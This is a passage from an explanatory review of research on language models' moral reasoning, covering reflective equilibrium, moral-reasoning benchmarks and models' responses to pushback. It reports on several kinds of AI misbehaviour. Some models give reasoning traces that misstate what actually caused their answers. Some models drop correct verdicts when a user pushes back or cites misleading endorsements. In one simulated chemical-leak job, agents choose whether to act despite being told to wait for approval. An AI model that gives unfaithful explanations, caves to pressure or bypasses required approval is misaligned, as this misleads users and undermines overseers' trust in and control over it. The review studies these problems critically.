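Greater sensitivity to consequences should therefore have its largest effect where the norm forbids acting, but the average ratings there did not change significantly. The comparison is inexact because the experiment measured acceptability ratings rather than choices, but the result is weak evidence that models and people shift for the same reason.

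Individual models differed too. GPT-4.1 groups became more accepting only of actions that broke a norm for a better outcome. Llama 3.3 groups became more favourable both to these actions and to choices with the worst outcomes, a shift that concern for consequences cannot explain.

Keshmirian and colleagues also used a questionnaire that measures equal concern for everyone separately from willingness to harm some people for the benefit of others. They report that groups became more impartial overall. But their estimates for individual models show that impartiality fell significantly in three of the six and did not change significantly in the rest, while willingness to harm rose in five. Greater willingness to harm is therefore a better-supported explanation than greater impartiality.

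### The comparison with fast and slow judgement in people

The group result resembles what Greene's dual-process theory predicts for people. More deliberation was associated with more consequentialist verdicts, but only in the personal dilemmas, where people feel the strongest aversion to causing harm. The re-checking result also has a parallel in people, who find some verdicts harder to reach than others.

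Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one differs from experiments that limit human deliberation. When psychologists hurry participants or give them a second task, they interfere with deliberation and can observe what remains, but a language model has no separate intuitive process to leave running. Reasoning models have also had extra training, so a difference between QwQ and an ordinary model may come from that training rather than from the reasoning trace.

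One proposed explanation of the shift in human groups is that being with others reduces stress and negative feelings, an effect with no obvious counterpart in a group of model copies. Keshmirian and colleagues also analysed the language of the models' arguments. Harm-focused, emotional and abstract language is associated with consequentialist verdicts in people, but it did not explain the models' shift.

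Reasoning also does not make models more consequentialist in general. In the everyday quarrels, explaining before judging slightly increased shared blame, which is neither a consequentialist nor a deontological change.

### Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

Even when a reasoning trace changes a model's verdict, the reasons stated in the trace may not be the cause. For example, a model that tends to prefer whichever option comes first might defend that option by appealing to a patient's autonomy. After a researcher swaps the options, it might defend the other one by appealing to the patient's suffering. Both traces would look like reasonable arguments, and neither would mention the order.

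*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence of this problem outside ethics. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that models' explanations can misrepresent what caused their answers, and Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same in reasoning traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, six classic dilemmas, one of them Kohlberg's story about Heinz and the drug. They asked the models to answer directly, to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models then assigned each answer to one of Kohlberg's six stages. People justify a choice by punishment or self-interest at the lowest stages, by social expectations and rules at the middle ones, and by abstract principles at stages 5 and 6.

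The models gave stage 5 or 6 answers in 86% of cases, compared with about 20% for people. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference. Even Ministral 8B, the smallest model, averaged 5.17.

The models' choices mostly matched their reasons, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). In some models, though, high-stage justifications often accompanied choices that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of stages 3 and 4, a mismatch they call "moral decoupling". It was largest in gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

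The mismatch is difficult to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify justifications. Someone can refuse to steal the drug because the law forbids it (stage 4) or because everyone's rights deserve equal respect (a higher stage), so the choice alone does not determine the stage. Some of the apparent decoupling may therefore come from assigning stages to choices.

Kasat and colleagues also argue that models which reach the same stage in every dilemma cannot be responding to the particular problem. But a person could reach the same stage with two different arguments, such as an appeal to human dignity in the lifeboat case and to mutual trust in the promise case.

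No human raters checked the stages. The three judge models gave similar average scores, from 5.35 to 5.47, but they could share a bias toward principled language. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and they describe their claim about fine-tuning as an inference from correlation.

A more direct test would be to replace one consideration in a trace with its opposite, let the model continue, and see whether the verdict changes. If it never does, that consideration probably had little influence. Kasat and colleagues suggest a different test, using dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding justification supports the wrong action.

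Haidt argues that people usually reach a moral verdict first and find their reasons afterwards. If he is right, a mismatch between a model's reasons and its choices would not show that it reasons less than people do.

### Moral competence and the problem of imitation

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that evaluations should test not only moral performance but also moral competence, meaning appropriate answers that depend on the morally relevant considerations. Part of the argument is practical, since a model that gets familiar cases right for irrelevant reasons may fail on an unfamiliar one. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May works, gives the example of relying on a model to allocate organ transplants.

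One obstacle is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any. Models learn from so much moral argument that they can discuss a dilemma convincingly whether or not the discussion influences the verdict. Moral decisions also depend on many considerations that vary with context, and people in different societies disagree about which answers are good.

Haas and colleagues recommend both adversarial and confirmatory tests. For example, a researcher could describe the switch case but mention that the five workmen have already left the track. A model that just repeats the usual discussion might still send the trolley towards the man on the side track. To confirm competence, researchers should check that the verdict changes when a relevant fact changes and stays the same when an irrelevant one does. Most experiments on flip rates test only irrelevant changes.

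A model that learned moral reasoning by imitation could still be competent at it, since people also learn to reason morally partly by copying others. If a model's verdicts followed the relevant considerations in many new and varied cases, it would matter less that the model had learned to do this from human writing. This would be good evidence for competence as Haas and colleagues define it, though not for understanding or concern in a fuller sense.

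### Picking out what matters

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) object that most evaluations focus on whether models match human judgements. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, tried to score the reasoning itself. It asked members of the public and six models to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weight them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers on each of these five points.

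The 12 scenarios in the first experiment came from published collections. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five points, and GPT-4o did better on four. For the second experiment, the researchers created 12 scenarios from unpublished stories. They removed morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details.

They estimated a score *β* for each model, with the human answers set at 0. The chance that an assessor prefers the model's answer to the human one is then

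$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

The table converts their scores for identifying relevant features into these chances. A dash means the model's answers did not differ significantly from the human answers.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

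Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal and conclude that tidy scenarios make the task much easier for a model. The direction of the result is plausible, but the differences are modest. Even Claude's answer would win about four comparisons in ten. In the second experiment, no model differed significantly from people in explaining the features or reaching a conclusion.

The human answers also make the reversal hard to measure. The researchers compared the models with the best of several human answers to each scenario. They made a new selection for the second experiment, and those answers may have been better than the first set. Each experiment had only 12 scenarios, so a few unusual ones could greatly affect the results.

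Professional philosophers also answered the new scenarios, and assessors did not rate their answers significantly higher than the public's on any point. Philosophers may be no better at this task, or untrained assessors may be unable to recognise better moral reasoning, in which case their ratings of the models are less informative too. On average, 73% of assessors chose the more popular answer in a comparison, compared with the 64% expected if eight people chose at random.

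### MoReBench and the reply to it

*MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, grades moral analyses with detailed marking schemes rather than general impressions. It covers 1,000 cases, some about people seeking advice and others about an AI system acting on its own. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for a good analysis, at least 20 per case, and a second expert reviewed each scheme. The criteria have weights from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical requirement.

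According to the paper, an analysis scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and avoids every negative one, and 0 if it does the opposite. Suppose a case had three criteria, with weights of 3, 2 and −1. An analysis that met the first, missed the second and avoided the third would earn 4 of the 6 available points, or 67. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, checks whether an analysis meets each criterion.

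The main results are for reasoning traces. The table gives the percentage of criteria that some of the 14 models satisfied.

| Model | Identifying considerations | Clear process | Logical process | Helpful outcome | Harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 48.4 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 33.6 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
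| DeepSeek R1 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 57.4 | 56.6 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
| All 14 models | 52.7 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

"Logical process", which covers how well a trace weighs considerations against each other, has the lowest average. (The paper's text gives this average as 41.5%, but its results for the 14 models average 47.9%.) The high harmlessness scores are less impressive than they look, because a trace can avoid harmful advice by leaving things out.

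Scores on MoReBench barely correlated with scores in mathematics, programming or general knowledge. Larger models often scored lower than smaller ones from the same family. Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, while smaller ones write longer traces and so meet more criteria. If that is right, an answer without a trace may involve more reasoning than it appears to.

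A low trace score may also be a poor measure of the model's advice. Chiu and colleagues usually had only generated summaries of traces from companies such as OpenAI, which hide the originals. Traces also aren't addressed to the user, so a model can leave its practical recommendations for the final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces scored very low, but its final answers scored highest of 13 models when Zhu and Lazar applied the same criteria to them.

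Lazar also worked on *Discerning What Matters*, but his paper with Zhu is much more optimistic. Zhu and Lazar had models write their own marking schemes and compared these with the philosophers' criteria. They found 5,181 pairs in which a philosopher's criterion and a model's criterion made the same or a closely related point. The models' final answers satisfied 81.4% of the philosophers' versions and 89.4% of the models' versions. The philosophers' versions often combined several demands or added a qualification such as "honestly", although MoReBench's instructions had asked for one aspect per criterion.

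The instructions had also asked for criteria that most good answers would meet. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria it judged too specific, and then had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The revision changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3. Each model's score rose by 16.8 to 20.8 points.

Some of the original criteria probably were unfair, because an answer can analyse a case well without following the particular argument a philosopher had in mind. But making criteria more general will usually raise scores, whether or not the originals were faulty. For example, a criterion might require an answer to weigh a patient's wishes against the family's and explain which matter more. A version that requires the answer only to consider the patient's wishes is easier to meet, because it no longer tests weighing, the ability on which models had scored worst.

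The results for small models add to this concern. Gemma 3 4B's score rose from 69.7 to 89.0, almost level with Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2. Either small models reason about these cases nearly as well as the best ones, or the new criteria no longer detect the difference. Chiu and colleagues had experts write deliberately poor, medium and good analyses, and the original criteria distinguished them. Repeating that check with the rewritten criteria would help decide between these explanations.

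Zhu and Lazar also say that nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is good or bad without a human comparison on the same task. MoReBench does include a small human comparison, in which two groups of experts wrote their best analyses of 30 cases, arguing for opposite conclusions. The groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55, so the criteria did not noticeably favour either side.

It is unclear how the philosophers' scores compare with the models', because the paper's text describes a scale from 0 to 100 but its formula runs from −1 to 1. If the philosophers' scores follow the formula, they equal about 77 out of 100, slightly higher than the scores of every model's final answers under the original criteria. If they are simple proportions, they equal about 54, and every model did better than the philosophers. The philosophers also wrote only about 500 words per case, and longer analyses have more chances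 to meet a criterion.

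## How verdicts ought to be revised

Someone who learns that her verdict on the footbridge case depends partly on whether the killer uses his muscles still has to decide what to believe about the case. Moral philosophers usually answer such questions with reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until they cohere. John Rawls named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Nelson Goodman had earlier described a similar procedure for rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

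### The procedure

The usual version has five steps.

1. Collect considered judgements, which are judgements made in good conditions for judging. According to Rawls, the person should be well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should have nothing to gain from either answer.
2. Find principles that fit these judgements, explain them and extend to new cases.
3. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, revise whichever is less credible.
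4. Bring in background theories, such as the psychology of intuition, and see whether they support the principles or cast doubt on the judgements.
5. Repeat until another round changes nothing.

A considered judgement can be about a single case or about something as general as the badness of suffering, but Rawls excludes judgements that people make with hesitation. Joseph Raz objected that a judgement held with low confidence is likely to be given up later, but that this is no reason to exclude it at the start. Suppose a man with far-right views feels a faint, uncertain attraction to equality. Rawls's filter would remove the one judgement that might have corrected the others. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium is enough*, argue that reflective equilibrium is more plausible without the filter.

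Someone who considers only cases and the principles that fit them is looking for *narrow* reflective equilibrium. Even this limited search can change people's minds. In an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Norman Daniels gives the example of people who think rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. They notice that everybody ages but nobody changes race, so a rule that treats the old and the young differently can still treat everyone equally over a lifetime. Some of them may come to accept rationing by age under certain conditions.

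*Wide* reflective equilibrium adds the arguments for rival moral theories and the background theories in step 4. Daniels requires the background theories to have some support of their own. If someone adopts a theory of persons only because it condemns pushing the man, and then cites that theory to support a principle against pushing, she counts the same judgement twice.

### The switch and the footbridge again

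Suppose Nora thinks the bystander may throw the switch but that pushing the man is wrong. Two principles also appeal to her. The *numbers principle* permits anyone to do whatever saves the most lives. The *killing principle* forbids killing one person to save others one would otherwise let die. The table shows how confident she is in each verdict and principle at first, and how confident she might be after each of two possible revisions.

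| Claim | At first | She keeps the killing principle | She keeps the numbers principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bystander may throw the switch | 80% | 30% | 90% |
| Pushing the man is wrong | 85% | 95% | 35% |
| Killing principle | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| Numbers principle | 60% | 5% | 65% |

If two claims cannot both be true, Nora's confidence in them should not add up to more than 100%. The killing principle forbids throwing the switch, yet her confidence in that principle and in her verdict on the switch adds up to 140%. Her confidence in the numbers principle and in her verdict on the push, which also conflict, adds up to 145%. She should therefore become less confident in at least one claim from each pair, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which.

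Nora might notice that the killing principle also explains why Foot's judge may not frame an innocent man and why a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient for his organs. She is almost certain of both verdicts, so the principle becomes more credible. She might then read Thomson's 2008 argument about a bystander who could also turn the trolley onto himself. Thomson held that the bystander need not give up his own life for the five, and therefore may not make the workman give up his. If this persuades her, she will drop her verdict on the switch.

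Nora might instead learn about the personal-force experiment and trust her reaction to the push less. If she also finds no good reason why a death she causes should matter more than five deaths she allows, she will drop her verdict on the footbridge. But the numbers principle also seems to permit the surgeon's killing, so she has to deal with that case. She could argue that people would avoid hospitals if surgeons did this, and that more of them would die as a result. That doesn't help with a surgeon who is sure to keep the killing secret. If she remains certain that even the secret killing is wrong, her position is unstable and she has to go on revising.

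If she can accept that consequence, both end points are defensible. In each, her remaining beliefs fit together, and she can say why she gave up the verdict she did. She could also keep both verdicts and give up both principles, but she would then need another principle, such as the doctrine of double effect, to explain why the cases differ.

Rechnitzer's *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium* (2022) applies an explicit version of the method to Thomson's 2008 paper. Thomson gives verdicts on the judge, the driver, the switch and the footbridge. If she rejected the killing principle, as she had in 1985, no principle would support three of these four verdicts. Rechnitzer concludes that Thomson can defend giving up her verdict on the switch, but that her final position is still not in reflective equilibrium.

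Rechnitzer's criteria also require a position to have support from background theories and to be at least as plausible as every available alternative. A person can therefore reach a point where no further adjustment helps and still not meet the criteria. This is some evidence that the method, when spelled out, does not automatically justify whatever a careful philosopher ends up believing.

### A formal model

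Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the procedure into a calculation. Their model has a fixed list of sentences with known logical relations. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. The model scores every combination of commitments and theory:

$$Z = 0.35\,A + 0.55\,S + 0.10\,F$$

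*A*, or account, measures how well the theory fits the current commitments. *S*, or systematicity, is higher when a few principles have many implications. *F*, or faithfulness, measures how far the person has kept her starting commitments. The formulas are

$$A = 1-\left(\frac{d_A}{N}\right)^2 \qquad S = 1-\left(\frac{t-1}{m}\right)^2 \qquad F = 1-\left(\frac{d_F}{N}\right)^2$$

where *N* is the number of sentences (not counting their negations), *t* is the number of principles, and *m* is the number of sentences that follow from them. The penalty *d<sub>A</sub>* adds 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication on which the person has no view. The penalty *d<sub>F</sub>* adds 1 for each starting commitment that she has denied or dropped. Because of the squares, a small misfit costs little and a large one costs a lot.

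The computer holds the commitments fixed and picks the theory with the best score. It then holds the theory fixed and picks the best commitments, and repeats the two steps until neither changes anything.

One of the examples has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. Suppose someone starts by accepting 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are inconsistent because 2 rules out 4. In the best result, sentence 1 is her only principle and she rejects sentence 2. Her theory then fits her new commitments perfectly, so *A* and *S* are both 1. She has denied one starting commitment, so *F* is 1 − (1/7)², or 0.980, and *Z* is 0.998. If she built her theory on sentence 2 instead, she would have to give up sentences 3 and 4, and *Z* would be 0.992.

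Now suppose she starts with 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. She has to give up two starting commitments under either theory, and both theories score 0.992. The computer's random choice determines which one she reaches. Nora's two end points are an informal version of this tie.

Beisbart and colleagues ran the model from 500 random starting points with the same seven sentences. In 95% of the runs it stopped at a state with the highest possible score, and in 75% of those the commitments matched the theory's implications exactly. When they randomly varied the weights in their four examples, 88% of runs reached the highest score.

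The simulations show that the method can be stated precisely and consistently, but not that its results are true, since the score doesn't measure truth. The method also leaves the choice of weights open. Critics often call reflective equilibrium too conservative, but in the model, how conservative it is depends on the weight given to faithfulness. The model is also simpler than Nora's problem because it treats all commitments as equally strong and has no separate place for background theories. Beisbart and colleagues think that researchers could add differences in strength and background theories.

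### Whether the method only tidies up prejudice

Richard Brandt objected that nobody has given a reason to think that a person's initial confidence in a moral belief corresponds to its credibility. If the starting judgements are prejudices, the method may just make them consistent. A man who is sure that random killing is a duty could be calm, well informed and disinterested, and so pass Rawls's test. Singer raises the same worry about the footbridge case, where he thinks the intuition's evolutionary origin discredits it.

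Defenders reply that this objection works better against narrow equilibrium than wide. Singer's evolutionary account is a background theory, so a person can consider it in step 4 and revise her verdict if it convinces her. Singer answers that a method that can absorb every criticism this way is close to vacuous.

T. M. Scanlon accepts much of that charge but points out that the method still rules out declaring a class of judgements justified before the process begins, or excluding a class of considered judgements from it. Here he disagrees with Singer, who thinks that intuitions about cases should not have a central role. On Scanlon's view, Singer has to show that his argument is more credible than the intuitions he attacks, and a general suspicion of intuition isn't enough.

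The man who believes in random killing is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares him to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism who otherwise follows scientific procedure. The comparison is fair, but accepting it means conceding Brandt's main point, because a good procedure cannot make up for starting points that have no credibility. Reflective equilibrium can improve judgements that are already mostly reasonable, but it cannot show from scratch that they are reasonable.

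Order effects are also harder to deal with than this reply suggests. A person who knows that order affects moral verdicts can try to compensate, but in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, encouraging philosophers to reflect did not reduce the effect. Nora would probably do better to ask people who saw the cases in a different order, rather than think harder about her own reactions.

### Whether it matters that there are many end points

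If two people can follow the method faithfully and reach opposite verdicts, it is unclear how the method justifies either verdict. Daniels accepts that narrow equilibrium leaves this problem unsolved, because one person may end up a utilitarian and another a Kantian. He replies that wide equilibrium gives them more to argue about. They can trace their disagreement to background theories, some of which are easier to assess than a bare clash of intuitions. In Nora's case, one route depends on how much personal force influences people's reactions, which experiments can help determine.

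Reflective equilibrium may narrow disagreement without ending it. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models a community that uses the method. Every individual in the model reached an equilibrium, but the community had surprising difficulty converging on a small number of them. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls seemed to think that everyone might reach the same wide equilibrium. By 1993 he had concluded that free people with different experiences would go on holding different moral views, and he hoped only that they could support the same political principles for different reasons.

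Scanlon recommends looking for the step at which two people diverged and asking who had the better reason there. If neither did, their positions may be equally justified. He doesn't regard this as relativism, since both people can accept that their views are equally well supported. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, review the main objections and find a version of the method that seems able to withstand them. Even so, the method might support either answer to the question of whether to push the man.

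### Trusting principles over cases

A simpler rule would be to choose a principle and accept every verdict it implies. The order in which someone reads the cases could then no longer affect her verdicts, and strong feelings about one case could not override the principle.

However, she needs a reason to believe the principle. If it just seems obvious to her that more lives matter more than fewer, she is relying on a very general considered judgement. It is hard to see why such judgements should always override judgements about cases. The rule would require someone who is 65% confident of the numbers principle and 99% confident that a surgeon may not secretly kill a patient to give up the belief she is surer of. The rule makes more sense if she has specific evidence against the judgement about the case, but then she should also revise it under reflective equilibrium.

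### Weighting theories by credence

Nora may have to act without ever deciding between the two principles. Under one approach to moral uncertainty, she estimates how good or bad an act is according to each principle, multiplies each value by her credence in that principle (how confident she is that it is true), and adds the results.

Suppose she has a credence of 70% in a theory that counts only lives, on which pushing the man gains four lives. She has a credence of 30% in a theory on which pushing violates his rights. If that violation is as bad as losing 20 lives, the expected value of pushing is

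$$0.7 \times 4 - 0.3 \times 20 = -3.2$$

and she should not push, although she thinks the theory that favours pushing is probably true. If the violation is only as bad as losing five lives, the result is +1.3 and she should push. The answer changes at about 9.3 lives.

Nora's decision therefore depends on how the wrong of pushing compares with the badness of the deaths, and neither theory supplies that comparison. A theory of rights may imply that pushing is seriously wrong without implying how many deaths would be equally bad, and on some such theories the question has no answer. If Nora avoided the comparison by acting on whichever theory she finds more credible, she would be ignoring a 30% chance of committing a serious wrong, no matter how serious it was.

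This approach also answers a different question from reflective equilibrium. It takes people's credences as given and tells them how to act while they are unsure. They still need a way to arrive at reasonable credences, and weighing principles against cases is an obvious candidate.

### Moving towards equally competent judges

Nora could also revise her view when she learns that others disagree. Suppose two judges each get 80% of hard yes-or-no cases right and make their errors independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and because they are equally accurate, each should be 50% confident in their own verdict. They are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, the chance that they are right is 64/68, or 94%.

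The result changes quickly if one judge is better. If the first judge gets 90% of cases right and the second 80%, the first should still be 69% confident when they disagree. The main difficulty is knowing who is equally competent. People can check a weather forecaster's record, but checking someone's moral record requires already knowing the right moral answers. Nora might judge competence by how well informed, careful and impartial people are, yet the man who believes in random killing could score well on all three.

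If she disqualifies everyone whose verdicts seem absurd to her, she is using her own verdicts to decide whose disagreement counts. That is reasonable for random killing, but in the footbridge case it would let her dismiss the people she might learn from. Comparing reasons, as Scanlon advises, is more useful there because it can show that one person has overlooked something, whereas averaging treats both verdicts alike.

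The same calculation applies to a single judge who gives opposite verdicts on two wordings of the same case. If the two wordings are equally trustworthy, neither verdict warrants more than 50% confidence until there is a further reason to prefer one.

### What could count as a model's considered judgement

To apply reflective equilibrium to a language model, a researcher first has to decide which of its outputs to use as starting points. Some of Rawls's conditions have rough counterparts. The researcher can put the relevant facts in the prompt and leave out emotional cues, which changed the ratings of several models in Saim and Jiang's experiment. The condition that the judge should have nothing to gain is harder to apply to a model. A model has no stake in the footbridge case, but its training rewarded answers that people liked, which can distort a verdict much as self-interest does.

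A behavioural test is probably more practical. A verdict could count as considered if the model gives it in nearly every sample, with the options in either order, under several wordings, and both with and without a reasoning trace. In MoralChoice terms, the marginal action likelihood would have to be close to 0 or 1. This would exclude many verdicts on close cases. Verdicts that reflect a bias affecting every version of the question could still pass, so passing would only make a verdict a candidate for revision.

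Daniels's requirement of independent support is also hard for a model to meet. A model can easily produce a principle that fits its verdicts on the trolley cases, because philosophers have published many such principles together with the same verdicts. If the principle and the verdicts come from the same texts, the fit between them is weak evidence for either. The evidence would be stronger if the principle also fit the model's verdicts on unfamiliar cases.

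Finally, a person who reaches an equilibrium usually keeps it. A user could lead a model through all five steps in one conversation, but the next user would get the old verdicts. A lasting revision requires a developer to retrain the model or change its standing instructions.

### Proposals to use the method in alignment

Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values or intentions. Yi, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, explain why a list of principles is not enough for this. Governments, companies and other organisations had published more than 80 guidance documents on AI ethics. Many of the principles were too vague to apply, others covered only narrow technical matters, and some conflicted. For example, full transparency can make a system easier to attack. Yi and colleagues call for a unified framework and offer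 what they call a conceptual paradigm for aligning models' values.

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that developers already do something like reflective equilibrium. They start with many inconsistent human judgements, filter them, propose principles, test the resulting model and repeat. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises its answers according to a written list of principles.

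Brophy thinks this falls short of wide equilibrium because revision goes mainly in one direction, from the principles to the answers. He compares the model to the US Supreme Court, which can reinterpret the Constitution without amending it. He recommends changing the principles in response to troubling cases, which he thinks would also make the process more legitimate.

The comparison is useful, but it leaves open whose equilibrium it would be. If a company's staff revise the principles after seeing bad answers, the staff are doing the reflecting and the model is closer to a source of test cases. That may be a good arrangement, and it means nobody has to decide whether a model has considered judgements. Brophy himself lists consciousness, emotion, agency and opacity as some of the places where the analogy fails.

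Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, use "equilibrium" in a narrower sense. A model that gives medical or legal advice has to balance the norms of that profession against general morality, for example when a duty to a client conflicts with the interests of others. The equilibrium is where the model strikes this balance in a particular situation, and Asscher and Musolesi propose finding it by giving models series of similar scenarios. Striking this balance need not involve revising either set of norms.

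These proposals are all conceptual. Beisbart and colleagues tested their formal model only in simulations with small sets of abstract sentences, so their results provide little evidence about whether reflective equilibrium would improve a language model's verdicts.

### Whether models are coherent enough

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* comes with an experiment, and its conclusion is much more pessimistic. It argues that aligning a system with any set of values requires the system's behaviour to follow a coherent policy, and it sets four conditions for one:

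- *Verdict stability*: paraphrasing a situation doesn't change the verdict.
- *Monotonicity*: as one morally relevant quantity increases, the verdict may change at some point but doesn't keep changing back and forth.
- *Decisiveness*: repeated runs of the same situation mostly give the same verdict.
- *Pareto viability*: the system doesn't choose an option if everyone affected prefers another one and the relevant authorities permit it.

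The researchers tested nine frontier models as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the agent monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. It has instructions to wait for approval, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a harmful spill. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of this scenario at each of five levels of harm, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a school. They ran each of the 25 versions 100 times. In further versions, they added information that made one option clearly better, such as a manager's permission to intervene.

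No model met the conditions in all three jobs. At one level of severity, paraphrasing alone shifted the rate at which a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. Success in one job did not predict success in another. The paper suggests that alignment cannot meaningfully apply to current agents built on language models.

The experiment gives good reason to distrust a safety test that uses only one wording. The broader conclusion is less secure. The 99 points are a maximum, and there were only three scenarios. The models also ran at a single sampling temperature, although the paper found that changing the temperature could move rates by up to 48 points. Decisiveness is a questionable requirement too, because the researchers designed the basic scenarios so that both options would be morally defensible. An agent that chooses at random between two equally good options isn't incoherent,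 though its unpredictability may be a serious fault in a chemical plant.

Incoherence is also a normal starting point for reflective equilibrium. Nora's beliefs were inconsistent at first, and she uses the method to make them more coherent. For a model, initial coherence may matter less than whether revision makes its verdicts more coherent and whether the improvement lasts.

### What developers tell their models

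Developers also write guidance on how their models should handle moral questions. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 describes something close to reflective equilibrium. Under it, Claude should adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other, and divide its confidence among several ethical views rather than commit to one. Claude should also treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

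The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec focus more on the user's own deliberation. By default, the model should describe the significant views on a contested question fairly and should not steer the user towards an agenda of its own. This leaves the user to weigh the views, whereas under Anthropic's text, the model should do some of the weighing.

Anthropic's warning about shared values amounts to giving faithfulness a high weight in the formal model. This protects against a user who argues step by step towards a harmful conclusion, since each step may look valid while the conclusion is plainly wrong. But when most people accepted slavery, a reasoner who treated every conflict with common opinion as a sign of error would have found it harder to condemn.

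## What models do when asked to reconsider

Suppose a user asks whether she was wrong to miss a friend's wedding for a work trip, and the model answers that she was. She might challenge this verdict in three ways:

- *A new reason*: "She told me months ago that she wouldn't mind."
- *A report of disagreement*: "Everyone I've asked thinks I did nothing wrong."
- *Mere pressure*: "I don't agree. Think again."

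A good reasoner would respond differently to each. What the friend said is relevant to whether the user did wrong, so it can justify a new verdict no matter who mentions it.

Disagreement is evidence if the people who disagree are competent and formed their views independently, like the two judges discussed earlier. The user's friends probably deserve less weight, because they have heard only her side and she chose whom to quote.

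Pressure from the user adds no information about the wedding, because a user who wants approval would object whether the verdict was right or wrong. Her objection is a reason to check the answer again, but not to expect a different one. A model that changes its verdict without a better reason shows sycophancy, a tendency to side with the user regardless of the merits.

### Endorsements without reasons

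Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how models respond when told what others think but not why. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, four Llama 3 models, Mistral-24B and two Qwen3 models, all since surpassed by newer systems. The models answered 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from the ETHICS benchmark, each with two options. They then answered the same questions preceded by a note claiming that experts, or most respondents, favoured one of the options.

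A helpful note favoured the benchmark's answer, and a misleading note favoured the other one. Kim and Flanigan also varied the strength of the notes and the instructions to the model, which gave 972,000 responses. They measured how often a helpful note corrected a wrong answer (the beneficial rate) and how often a misleading note made the model abandon a right one (the harmful rate). Their main measure is

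$$A = \frac{\text{beneficial rate}}{\text{harmful rate}}$$

A model that follows good advice more readily than bad advice has a ratio above 1. These are the averages for the strongest notes:

| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers matching the benchmark without a note | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Beneficial rate | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Harmful rate | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Average of the models' ratios | 1.58 | 1.04 |

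Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can distinguish good pressure from bad on factual questions but are "direction-blind" on moral ones. The claim about factual questions is true only on average. GPT-4o's ratio on these questions was 3.26, but three of the nine models had ratios below 1.

### Why a moral ratio near 1 proves little

The moral half of the claim depends on the benchmark's labels. The misleading note contradicts a first answer labelled right and the helpful note contradicts one labelled wrong, so only the label determines whether a change counts as harmful or beneficial. If the labels are unrelated to the model's judgement, they divide its answers into two random groups. The model will then change its answer about equally often in each, and the ratio will be close to 1 whatever the model does.

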